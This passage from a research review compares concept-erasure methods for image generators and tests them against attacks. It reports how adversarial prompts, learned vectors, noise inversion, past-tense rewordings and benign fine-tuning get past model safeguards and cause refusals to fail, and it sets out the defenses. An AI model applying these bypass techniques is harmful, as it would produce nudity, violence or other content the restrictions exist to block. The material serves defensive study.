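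In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared ESD, UCE and Receler under several kinds of input. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplane, cat and truck, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used 150 ordinary prompts per category. They used an object detector to check whether each image contained an object from the category. The unmodified generator produced one 96.1% of the time.

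| Input | Access to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts naming the object | None | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimized adversarial prompts | None | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word vector learned on the original model | None | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Word vector learned on the erased model | Weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise from a picture, computed with the original model | None | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
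| Starting noise from a picture, computed with the erased model | Weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

"None" means that the attacker prepares the input without reading the erased model's weights. The attacker still needs a way to submit the input, and most text-only services don't accept a vector or a noise pattern.

The adversarial prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, which finds the difference between prompts with the concept and prompts without it, then searches for wording that adds that difference. Adversarial training clearly helped against this attack, since Receler did no worse than with ordinary prompts. It also helped against learned vectors, but Receler still had a high failure rate, 56.0%, against an attacker with the weights.

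Attackers without the weights can improve their results with little effort. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the pictures used to learn the vectors on the original model, the attack's success rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0% against ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% against UCE, but hardly changed against Receler.

Erasure was incomplete even on ordinary prompts. When asked for a car, the ESD model still produced one in 59.3% of images, and the Receler model in 50.7%. Pham and colleagues had found erased objects in only 0.2% of ESD's images, but they mostly tested narrow categories, such as cassette players and golf balls. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are hard to erase because they vary so much. If that is right, broad concepts such as violence will also be hard to erase.

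The last two rows of the table need a more cautious reading. Some samplers add no randomness of their own, so a program can run them backward from a finished picture to the noise that would have produced it. Running the generator forward from that noise with an empty prompt then gives back something close to the original picture, so an attacker who gets a forbidden picture this way already had one much like it. The attack's success shows a real gap in an image-editing tool, but it is weaker evidence that the model can invent such pictures by itself.

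UCE's figure is 95.2% because the method changes how the generator responds to particular text vectors, and an empty prompt contains almost nothing for the edit to act on.

Weng and colleagues' defense, IRECE, finds the part of the half-finished image associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. With noise computed on the erased model, it cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE, and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. IRECE runs during sampling, so it protects a hosted editing service but not downloaded weights.

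### Whether the concept is gone

An image model with an erased concept may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have stopped responding to its name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first destruction and the second avoidance. It tests ten objects and three art styles with several probes, because an erasure method can pass one probe and fail another.

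One probe starts an image with the original generator and finishes it with the generator from which the concept was erased. Another adds extra noise after each denoising step, so that the generator explores a wider range of images than usual, and keeps the best match from several runs. The table gives the share of images that a classifier recognized as the erased concept. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

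| Method | Concept named | Learned word vector | Finishing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

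Gradient ascent trains the generator to make pictures of the concept less likely. Models erased with gradient ascent or STEREO resisted nearly every attack but lost much of their ability to draw unrelated things. Models erased with UCE, RECE or ESD kept most of that ability, but attacks easily recovered the concept. One attack isn't enough to test an erasure method. Optimized adversarial prompts recovered the concept from RECE only 7.2% of the time, while learned vectors recovered it 58.2% of the time. STEREO was also less thorough than it first appears, since it finished 21.2% of the pictures as the erased concept when the original generator drew the first ten steps instead of five.

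*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, a later method that seems to avoid the trade-off. HiRM changes only the first block of the text encoder, training it so that the encoder's final output for the concept points somewhere else. One version scored 9.4% when finishing pictures and 7.0% with extra noise, while recognition of unrelated concepts stayed at 81.1%. Lee, Kim and Hwang took the other methods' scores from Lu and colleagues, so small differences between HiRM and those methods may come from the setup.

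However, HiRM leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network keeps whatever ability it had to draw the concept, and anyone with the downloaded files can put the original text encoder back. The concept is therefore still in the model despite HiRM's low scores, which suggests that these two probes can't always distinguish thorough avoidance from destruction.

Other probes can overstate how much of an erased concept remains. *TINA* (2026) optimizes the starting noise until an erased model reproduces a given picture without any text, and treats success as definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists. Five months later, its extended version, *TINA+* (2026), reported that such optimization can produce recognizable pictures of the target even from a generator with random weights, which has learned nothing, so the earlier claim of proof was too strong. *TINA+* adds constraints that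 keep the noisy intermediate images close to what a diffusion model would normally produce, which makes a success more informative.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues compared the original generator's internal activity on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. They identified a few dozen features that were linked to the concept and responded more weakly after erasure. They then added the original feature values back while the erased generator was running, without changing its weights or the prompt.

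For nudity, this restored the concept in 48% to 77% of test images across five erasure methods, while adding the same values to random features restored it in at most 6%. Bicycles came back in 81% to 100% of images. Monet's style never came back, and most other styles and copyrighted characters returned only occasionally. These are the better results from two ways of choosing where to intervene, so they somewhat overstate how well the probe works.

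Shi and colleagues point out that the added values carry information about the concept, so the erased model may be drawing on those values rather than on knowledge it retained. Some of the counted successes showed only textures or parts of the object. The probe also requires the original generator, and an attacker who has that doesn't need the erased one. The probe is useful for diagnosis, and the difference between its results for nudity and Monet suggests that the same erasure method can remove some concepts much more thoroughly than others.

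### Newer defenses and their cost

Two defenses from 2026 try to resist attacks without the losses seen in STEREO. AEGIS, like Human Feedback Inversion, starts from the observation that a single word covers a concept poorly. When Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD, the generator's predictions moved a long way for "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". An adversarial prompt can use what remains of the concept around those words.

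AEGIS therefore replaces ESD's fixed target with a text vector that it keeps adjusting toward the center of the whole group of related meanings. A second component penalizes changes to the weights and adjusts that penalty when it conflicts with erasure. UnlearnDiffAtk is a white-box attack that optimizes a separate prompt for each test case. Putting the new target into ordinary ESD cut the attack's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06%.

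With the full AEGIS method, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8.45% of cases for nudity. P4D, another white-box prompt attack, succeeded in 12.06% and Ring-A-Bell in 3.52%. FID, where lower is better, rose from 16.7 to 17.4. SalUn, which retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept, held UnlearnDiffAtk to 11.27% but doubled FID to 33.6. STEREO held the attack to 14.08% with an FID of 18.3. The usual test set for UnlearnDiffAtk has 142 prompts, so AEGIS and SalUn differ by about four successful prompts.

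AEGIS did less well on other concepts and on another model. P4D still recovered van Gogh's style in 36% of cases and churches in 28%. When Li and colleagues repeated the nudity experiment on Stable Diffusion v2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 26.76% of cases and P4D in 35.92%. AEGIS still did better than any other method they tried on that model, but results from v1.4 may not carry over to other models.

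VisualErase, from Xiang and colleagues, defines the concept with pictures instead of a word. The training data consist of pairs: a source image that shows the concept, and an edited counterpart with the same scene but without it. Image-editing software adds clothing, replaces a celebrity's face or turns a painting into a realistic scene. The program adds noise to the source,

noisy source = *α* × source + *σ* × noise

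and trains the generator to predict

target = (noisy source − *α* × counterpart) / *σ*

where *α* and *σ* are the amounts of signal and noise at that step. If the generator subtracts this predicted noise, what remains is the counterpart. So a half-formed unwanted picture turns into its harmless version.

The method trains this response with both the source's prompt and an empty prompt. Training with the empty prompt defends against *TINA+*, which recovered van Gogh's style in 66% of cases after training with the source's prompt alone and in 0% after training with both. A further term preserves the generator's behavior on the counterparts. Without it, FID was 22.0 instead of 14.7.

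Xiang and colleagues ran seven attacks. Six used prompts or learned vectors, and the seventh, *TINA+*, used starting noise. The highest success rate of any attack against VisualErase was 0% for van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift's face and 0.1% for nudity, which was scored under the strict judging rule described earlier. STEREO also blocked nearly all the text-based attacks, but *TINA+* recovered the style in 46% of cases, the face in 94% and nudity in 47.5%. VisualErase raised FID from 14.0 to 14.7 when erasing the style and to 15.5 when erasing nudity, and lowered it slightly when erasing the face.

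These are the best published results of the group, but the test slightly favors the defense. The same team designed both *TINA+* and VisualErase, and trained VisualErase on the empty-prompt route that *TINA+* tests. An attacker who knew about the paired training might look for kinds of nudity unlike those in the 109 training pairs, which none of the seven attacks does deliberately.

Three of these papers ran UnlearnDiffAtk against generators with nudity erased, and their results differ enormously.

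| Generator | Lee, Kim and Hwang | Li and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 78.2% | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 5.6% |
| UCE | 35.2% | 79.6% | 7.7% |
| RECE | 21.8% | 72.5% | 2.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Not tested | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | Not tested | 14.1% | 0.0% |

Part of the difference comes from how images were judged, since Xiang and colleagues counted only recognizable explicit nudity. Part probably comes from how each team applied the methods. Lee, Kim and Hwang erased nine nudity-related terms at once, which may explain why UCE and RECE did better in their experiments than in the *AEGIS* experiments. Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, including AdvUnlearn, which normally changes the text encoder. Even the ranking of ESD and UCE varies between papers. But STEREO beats ESD, UCE and RECE in both studies that include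 it, so strong adversarial training does seem to have an advantage.

Estimates of how much erasure harms image quality also vary. For RECE after erasing nudity, Xiang and colleagues reported an FID of 14.5, Li and colleagues reported 17.6, and Lee, Kim and Hwang reported 29.7.

There is less evidence on newer generators. Lee, Kim and Hwang tested FLUX.1 with three ready-made sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts. The unmodified model produced nudity for 88.4% of the prompts in one set, compared with 65.3% after UCE, 41.1% after ESD and 29.5% after EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. Adding HiRM's edited text encoder lowered ESD's rate to 12.6% and EraseAnything's to 3.2%, with almost no change in how well images matched ordinary captions. But nobody had optimized these prompts against the combined defenses, and prompts optimized that way would probably succeed more often.

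### Restrictions learned from labels

None of these studies attacked a restriction learned from human labels, so what follows is inference. Human Feedback Inversion is the closest case, because SDD trains the generator to treat the vector learned from labels like an empty prompt. This is nearly what ESD-x would do with *η* set to 0. ESD-x kept concepts out when the prompt named them, but a learned vector brought them back in 65.9% of images. A restriction installed with SDD would probably fail similarly against an attacker who has the weights and some example pictures. SDD also trains repeatedly on its own remaining failures, which might make the restriction somewhat stronger.

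Collecting more labels of the same kind, even 6,500 instead of 650, probably wouldn't stop these attacks. More labels would better define which pictures count as unwanted, but the attacks mostly exploit how narrowly the weight edit applies. They work even when the concept is as clear-cut as "French horn".

Better labels could help indirectly. AEGIS cut attack success by about two thirds only by moving ESD's target toward the center of the concept. A token vector learned from 50 pictures that people found objectionable may be closer to that center than the word "nudity" is. The evidence is mixed, though, because the learned token made exposed body parts more common with six of eight other removal methods.

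A small labeling budget might do more good in a method like VisualErase, which used 50 image pairs for a face, 109 for nudity and 1,000 for a style. Someone has to check that each edited picture lacks the unwanted content and is otherwise intact, and a few hundred judgments would be enough for that. People could also label the images that seem to show the erased concept during adversarial training, so that the next round targets real failures instead of a detector's mistakes.

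If a service accepts only text, an adversarially trained restriction could plausibly hold about as well against optimized prompts as against ordinary ones, as Receler did. If the weights can be downloaded, attackers can also submit learned vectors, so the results for those attacks are the better guide, although they don't cover attackers who retrain the model.

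## Paraphrased, indirect and translated requests

Getting around a restriction doesn't always take learned vectors or search software. Anyone can ask for the same thing in other words, and a chatbot can supply the words. The result reads as normal text, so a filter that looks for gibberish won't notice it. Training against optimized strings doesn't necessarily help either. R2D2, a language model with exactly that training, complied with 23% of harmful requests as written, but with 98% after up to twenty machine-written rewordings of each, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*

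Rewording a request also shows whether the developer has restricted a concept or only a word. If an image generator ignores the word "nudity" but draws an undressed person when the prompt describes one, only the word is restricted. Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods they attacked were probably doing something close to this, a kind of input filtering.

### Prompts that never name the content

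The I2P prompts were an early test of this kind, since the users who wrote them weren't trying to bypass any restriction. Around the same time, *Receler* (2023) showed sample images in which the erased concept stayed absent under paraphrased prompts that never mention it.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, instead asked the public to look for such prompts. Participants typed a harmless-looking prompt, saw up to twelve images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any image they considered harmful. They knew nothing about the models and could change only the wording of the prompt, but they could try as often as they liked. In the first round, in 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs, and five trained raters checked each pair.

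In about 470 prompt-image pairs (31%), the raters agreed that the prompt was safe and the image was unsafe. In many of the other pairs, they judged the prompt unsafe too, often because of coded language. The collection gives no attack success rate because people submitted only the attempts they thought had worked. Participants tried roughly ten distinct prompts for each one they submitted, but one participant made more than 7,000 of the attempts.

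Some participants described things that only look like blood. Others wrote that an image should not contain something, and the models included it anyway. The words most closely associated with sexual images were mainly artists' names and art-site jargon, which are unlikely to appear on a list of forbidden words. This pattern may partly reflect the habits of a few participants, but it shows why a model can still produce sexual images after the word "nudity" is erased.

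Language models have since made this kind of testing much faster. In *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), four chatbots expanded 1,000 of the human prompts into 27,650 variants in about twelve hours of computing. When the variants were run on five older image models, NudeNet flagged 31% of the resulting images, Stable Diffusion's own filter 36% and Q16 12%. The figures for the original human prompts were 41%, 15% and 18%, so which prompts worked better depends on the detector. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images from prompts meant to elicit stereotypes and 36% of those from prompts meant to elicit sexual content, so the flag rates are a poor measure of whether a prompt produced the harm it was written for.

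### Implicit prompts on newer image models

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, September 2026) automated the search on newer generators. The attacker is a language model that has access only to the target's images, not its weights. It starts from 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and rewrites each one over 20 rounds, while a second model scores the results and explains what was harmful. This is more persistent than ordinary paraphrase, but every prompt is still readable text.

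An attempt succeeds if OpenAI's moderation service rates the prompt as safe and an automatic judge rates at least one of three images as harmful. On the commercial service, the prompt must pass that service's own moderation instead. The team scored the attack with three judges, and three trained annotators also reviewed 220 prompt-image pairs for each of the open models.

| Target | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of annotators |
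|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-aligned | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-aligned | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% | 15.0% |
| Commercial Stable Diffusion service | 50.45% | 38.00% | 1.15% | Not tested |

Safety alignment, tested here with models from SafetyDPO, roughly halves the success rate according to the first two judges but makes no visible difference according to the annotators' majority vote. The comparison is confounded because the aligned models are also older and produce less convincing images, and with 220 pairs per model, a four-point gap could be chance. Still, the annotators' votes don't support the idea that this alignment protects against indirect requests.

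The human rates are probably closer to what most readers would call a successful attack. Gemma also supplied the feedback during the search, so the attacker may have partly learned what Gemma flags. SafeSearch covers few kinds of harm besides adult and violent content. For an attack to count, the annotators had to agree both that the prompt looked innocent and that the image was harmful. Several of the published prompts that passed moderation describe bloody scenes outright, so they are evidence of a weak text filter more than of a hidden meaning.

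The averages also mix very different kinds of content, including political imagery and spam. Gemma's rate for sexual content on the commercial service was 15.5%, less than a third of the overall rate.

### Training the text encoder to treat related wordings alike

TEA, the August 2026 method from Farashah and colleagues, tries to stop these workarounds in the text encoder. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 prompts describing nudity and five harmless counterparts for each, which keep the subject and setting but add clothing, such as a summer dress. This gives 250 pairs without anyone labeling images.

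A small network called a discriminator then tries to tell from the encoder's output whether a prompt came from the explicit or the harmless group. The encoder trains to fool it, while a second term keeps the harmless prompts close to their original vectors. Farashah and colleagues prove a simple bound that motivates this design:

unsafe rate on explicit prompts ≤ unsafe rate on harmless prompts + gap

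Each classifier in a broad family flags some share of each group, and the gap is the largest difference between those two shares for any one classifier. If no classifier can tell the groups apart, explicit prompts are no more likely than harmless ones to produce nudity. But this bound applies only to the kinds of prompts in the explicit group, not to an indirect request that resembles neither group.

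The test on I2P is important because the training prompts mostly name nudity, while the I2P prompts come from ordinary users. TEA cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in Stable Diffusion v1.4's images by more than 99%, to eight. Detections of male bodies fell about as much as those of female bodies, although the training prompts were mostly about women. The encoder seems to have learned something broader than the phrases it was trained on.

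An ablation suggests why. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "nude woman" the vector for "woman" also carries some of the meaning of "nude". When the team aligned only the words that name the concept, one ready-made set of optimized prompts succeeded 28.3% of the time. Aligning every word in the prompt reduced this to 1.2%.

Across three such sets, the average attack success rate fell from 92.6% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and from 42.8% to 7.5% on version 3.5. Farashah and colleagues also used the encoders trained for version 3.5 directly in FLUX.1-dev. There, the share of images that LlavaGuard rated unsafe fell below 1% on two of the sets, but only from 46.8% to 16.5% on the third.

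TEA does reduce image quality somewhat. On version 3.5, its images matched ordinary captions less well than those of the two competing methods, and its FID was worse (11.0, against 8.9 and 9.8). When the team erased ten celebrities from version 1.4 at once, a classifier's accuracy on 100 other celebrities dropped from 89.8% to 82.6%. The developer also has to know in advance what to erase, and anyone who has the files can undo TEA as easily as HiRM.

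### Past-tense requests to language models

Language models allow a cleaner experiment because a request can be reworded with almost no change in meaning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed only the grammar, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to twenty times. The attack requires only ordinary chat access and counts as successful on a request if any reply is harmful.

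GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests when they were made directly, 57% after one past-tense rewording and 88% after twenty, as judged by GPT-4. A stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, put the last figure at 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance rose from 0% to 53% and Llama-3 8B's from 0% to 27%. If every request had a 57% chance of working on each try, practically all of them would have worked within twenty tries, so the model must have resisted a minority of requests much more than the rest.

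The attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain words that are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. Requests in the future tense also succeeded less often than those in the past tense, with a success rate of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because the models treat questions about history as less harmful. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, still complied with 84% and 78% of past-tense requests, although their answers were often less specific.

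Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests rewritten in the past tense. The researchers trained it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed into the training data.

| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success, 20 tries | Borderline harmless requests refused |
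|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The model could easily learn to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, but most of the settings that stopped the attack also made it refuse a large share of harmless requests. The result resembles OpenAI's run with 518 human-rated replies, where a small safety set taught the model to be cautious more readily than to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training examples also used the same rewording as the test, and a developer could collect those 394 examples only after learning that the rewording gets past the model's refusals.

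These language models are all from 2024 or earlier. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tried the idea on two current commercial image models, Gemini's Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2, and on the older open model SDXL. A single past-tense rewording succeeded for 33.8% of requests on average, as judged by GPT-4o. An adaptive version, which added more historical framing after a refusal and pushed for worse content after a success, reached 62.3%. The paper's abstract gives higher rates of 83%, 67% and 100% for the three models, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

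With one rewording, SDXL produced harmful pictures 37.5% of the time, and the two commercial models averaged 32%. SDXL has no trained refusals, so many of its failures must have other causes, such as a reworded prompt that no longer leads to a harmful picture. The commercial models' safeguards seem to have stopped relatively few of the reworded prompts that could still lead to one.

*ADVERSA* (2026) tested three newer chatbots in March 2026, using an automated attacker that held five conversations of up to ten rounds with each. The attacker obtained harmful content from Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations and from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. Three of the four successes came in the first round, and two of those presented the request as academic research. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, so the results can't rank the models. But they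 show that a plausible framing could still work on leading models at the first attempt.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tested whether training on plain requests carries over to disguised ones. They fine-tuned open reasoning models on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones that sound sensitive. For the Qwen 7B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, the share of unsafe or controversial answers to WildJailbreak prompts stayed at 83% after this training. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 82% to 74%.

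Yong and Bach got much better results with their 50 plain requests. The written reasoning in those examples could explain the difference, and so could the earlier safety training behind s1.1-7B. Scoring also matters, since Yin and colleagues put the same DeepSeek model's failure rate at 38%, not 83%, on prompts from the same collection.

The more surprising result in *Beyond Routine Compliance* comes from training only on 72,000 trick questions with false premises or misleading wording. The paper classes under 1% of them as safety-related. This training lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 72% for the DeepSeek model and 64% for Qwen3-4B, and both models refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before. Learning to look past a question's wording may therefore help against rewording more than training on additional plain refusals does, although both models still failed on most of the disguised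 prompts.

### Translated requests

Translating a request changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it should be a hard test for a restriction tied to words. There is less evidence on translation than on paraphrase, but it is somewhat reassuring. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier work in which the usual alignment methods for language models generalized across languages, and they find it curious that the same methods fail across tenses. One possible explanation is that a translated request still asks for the same thing now, whereas a past-tense request can pass for a history question.

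*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tested whether image models still generated celebrities that had been erased from them when prompted in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The unmodified model scored 0.686 on average. After erasure, the scores were 0.001 with UCE, 0.008 with Receler, 0.071 with ESD and 0.128 with AC. These scores are probably the share of images in which a classifier recognized the celebrity, which would mean that erasure worked well in all five languages. The benchmark describes higher scores as better robustness, but that would make the unmodified model the most robust.

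Even on that reading, celebrities are an easy case. "Brad Pitt" is spelled the same way in all five languages, so a method that blocks only the name should pass, although AC's score of 0.444 for Taylor Swift shows that this isn't guaranteed. Nudity or violence would be a better test, since the words for them differ between languages. Using languages that don't have the Latin alphabet would also improve the test.

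### Whether scoring the image makes wording irrelevant

Censored sampling appears to avoid this problem entirely, because its reward model doesn't use the prompt. A synonym, a euphemism or a Portuguese translation that leads to the same pictures therefore gets the same treatment as the plain request. This is an advantage over a word list or an edited text encoder, which can miss a phrase it doesn't cover.

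But wording also affects which pictures the generator is likely to make, and so it changes the odds of a harmful picture before the restriction divides them. Indirect wording can also lead to unusual pictures. If the labeled examples of gore all show realistic wounds, the reward model may give a good rating to a scene that uses something else to represent blood. That rating would sometimes be correct because the picture is harmless, but in other cases it would be an error that an attacker could exploit.

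The separation isn't complete during generation either, because the predicted picture that the reward model rates at each step already reflects the prompt.

Yoon and colleagues used only one text prompt, so their experiments don't measure robustness to paraphrased, indirect or translated requests. *Adversarial Nibbler* provides indirect evidence, because Quaye and colleagues ran Google's text and image classifiers on the same submissions. The text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that raters considered unsafe. The image classifiers did clearly better, but still missed 14% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. The researchers suspect that the image classifiers miss some harms because indirect prompts produce images unlike their training data, or harms too subtle for them to detect.

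A reward model with those error rates would cut the odds of an unwanted image only about sixfold, compared with 25-fold for stray text in Stable Diffusion. One trained on a few hundred labels could do worse, although its task would be narrower than recognizing every kind of harm. Researchers could test this directly by applying censored sampling to several wordings of the same request and checking whether the odds fall by the same factor each time.

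Ignoring the prompt also discards useful information. The submitted image was unsafe 64% of the time when both the raters and the text classifiers considered the prompt safe, and 87% of the time when the raters considered it unsafe but the classifiers missed it. This information matters most when the harm isn't apparent from the type of object shown. For example, some images in *PAST2HARM* are invented newspaper pages about real politicians, which a small image classifier would have little chance of telling from a harmless front page.

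## Fine-tuning after the restriction is in place

Other people often train a generator further after its developer has restricted it. Customers teach image models a house style, a product or a face, and hosting companies adapt their models to new markets. This benign fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the restriction. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) warned that a model can reacquire a forgotten concept just from learning other things.

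The most relevant experiment for small labeling budgets comes from the group behind SDD, the training method that Human Feedback Inversion uses to install its restriction. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with SDD and with ESD, fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless cartoons, and checked whether the nudity came back. They used a text description rather than human labels to specify what SDD should remove, so the experiment tests how durable SDD's restriction is but not the concept that Human Feedback Inversion learned from 650 responses.

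### Harmless cartoons bring nudity back

The team used three sets of cartoon pictures: Pokémon, which has no people; Naruto, which does; and 1,000 pictures from the anime art site Danbooru. They looked through all the pictures to exclude nudity and checked the captions for harmful words, although some Danbooru pictures are mildly suggestive. Training ran for 5,000 steps with four pictures per step, or about twenty passes through a set of 1,000.

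The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over two sets of explicit prompts and two sets of indirect ones. In the "full" columns, the restriction and the later training both changed the generator's own weights. In the "LoRA" columns, each was applied as a small add-on instead.

| Fine-tuned on | No restriction | ESD, full | SDD, full | ESD, LoRA | SDD, LoRA | ESD, add-ons trained separately | SDD, add-ons trained separately |
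|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 56.5% | 11.5% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Pokémon | 47.0% | 17.8% | 14.8% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Naruto | 53.0% | 24.3% | 21.8% | 14.0% | 27.5% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Danbooru | 52.5% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Average of the three | 50.8% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 17.1% | 29.1% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the full version of SDD made the odds of an exposed body about 29 times lower than with the unrestricted generator. After fine-tuning, they were only about three times lower than with an unrestricted generator trained on the same pictures. NudeNet gives many false positives, but they probably don't explain the increase in the restricted generator's rate, because the unrestricted generator's rate fell slightly after the same training.

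The averages combine very different results across prompt sets. On the most explicit set, the rate for the full version of SDD rose from 7% to 69% after training on Danbooru, close to the original generator's 80%. On the user-written I2P prompts, it rose from 6% to 16%. Even on clean prompts, the share of exposed bodies with the LoRA version rose from 1% to 19%, above the original generator's 14% before any fine-tuning.

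Kim, Choi and colleagues saw something similar in FLUX.1. The model drew a signature in 3% of requests for a signed portrait before fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures and in 25% after, although the Pokémon pictures contained no signatures. It also produced more explicit images, but the paper gives no rate for those. FLUX.1's developer hasn't disclosed what safety training it did, so it is less clear here that fine-tuning undid a deliberate restriction.

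### The restriction goes before the new style arrives

With the ESD models, the share of unsafe images rose steeply early in fine-tuning, while the images came to resemble the cartoons only gradually. Stopping early, a common way to limit the side effects of fine-tuning, could therefore easily leave a customer with a generator that has lost its restriction but hasn't yet learned the style.

This can start with very little data. The team varied the Pokémon set from 5 to 848 pictures. With the smallest sets, safety got worse almost immediately, then stabilized or partly recovered as the model memorized its few pictures. With larger sets, the unsafe rate kept climbing, reaching 70% in some SDD runs. That figure probably comes from NudeNet's broader classifier, which also counts suggestive images, because at the end of the main Pokémon runs the detector found exposed body parts in only 2% to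 5% of images from the same kind of prompt. A higher learning rate brought the nudity back sooner.

To find the cause, Kim, Choi and colleagues took the model apart. When both the restriction and the new style are LoRA add-ons, the generator's weights are a simple sum:

weights = original + safety add-on + style add-on

The researchers could therefore attach each add-on separately or reverse its sign. Subtracting the safety add-on from the original generator produced explicit images even for a mildly suggestive prompt, so that add-on had learned to suppress nudity. Subtracting the style add-on reduced nudity somewhat, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The style add-on was trained only on Pokémon pictures, so it can't have learned nudity from them and had apparently learned to cancel the safety add-on instead.

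The evidence from subtraction consists of sample images, but a related test gave numerical results. The team trained two add-ons on five photographs of sneakers, one with the safety add-on attached and one without it. They then attached each to the original generator, without the safety add-on, and used an explicit prompt. Training alongside the safety add-on had made the sneaker add-on promote nudity. The generator produced harmful images 62% of the time with that add-on, compared with 32% with the other.

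Kim, Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning objective, which trains the generator to predict noise accurately on whatever pictures it is given. The safety training had moved the weights away from a point where those predictions were very good, and moving back toward that point improves them faster than learning what a Pokémon looks like. This explanation fits the timing well, although the paper infers it from the images and doesn't measure how the weights move. If it is right, the problem comes from the ordinary training objective, and the researchers suspect it may be fundamentally unavoidable.

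### Training the two add-ons separately

Their remedy, Modular LoRA, follows from this account. The developer trains the safety add-on and then removes it. The customer's style add-on is then trained on the original generator, which has no safety training to cancel, and the developer attaches both add-ons when the generator is used. With SDD, exposed bodies appeared in 1.8% of images on average, fewer than before the fine-tuning. With ESD, the rate was 6.1%.

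Separate training also worked on prompts for harmful imagery in general, though the initial rate of harmful images was much higher. Q16 flagged 41.4% of images from the LoRA version of ESD before fine-tuning, 66.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 48.7% after separate training. The separately trained models learned new subjects about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones.

A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could adopt this method fairly easily, since it controls every step. The method is much less useful for weights that people download. The customer's training needs the unrestricted generator, so the developer would have to publish what the restriction was meant to prevent, plus an add-on that users could leave off. Users could also subtract the add-on, just as they could reverse the sign of the guidance term in censored sampling. The paper describes the method as an intermediate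 solution.

### Eleven methods under the same fine-tuning

SPQR, the benchmark from Alam and colleagues, covers many more methods. It applies the same training to eleven restricted versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The main test trains the whole denoising network on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, then measures how the unsafe rate on harmful prompts has changed. The paper defines its robustness score as

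robustness = 1 / (1 + exp(drift))

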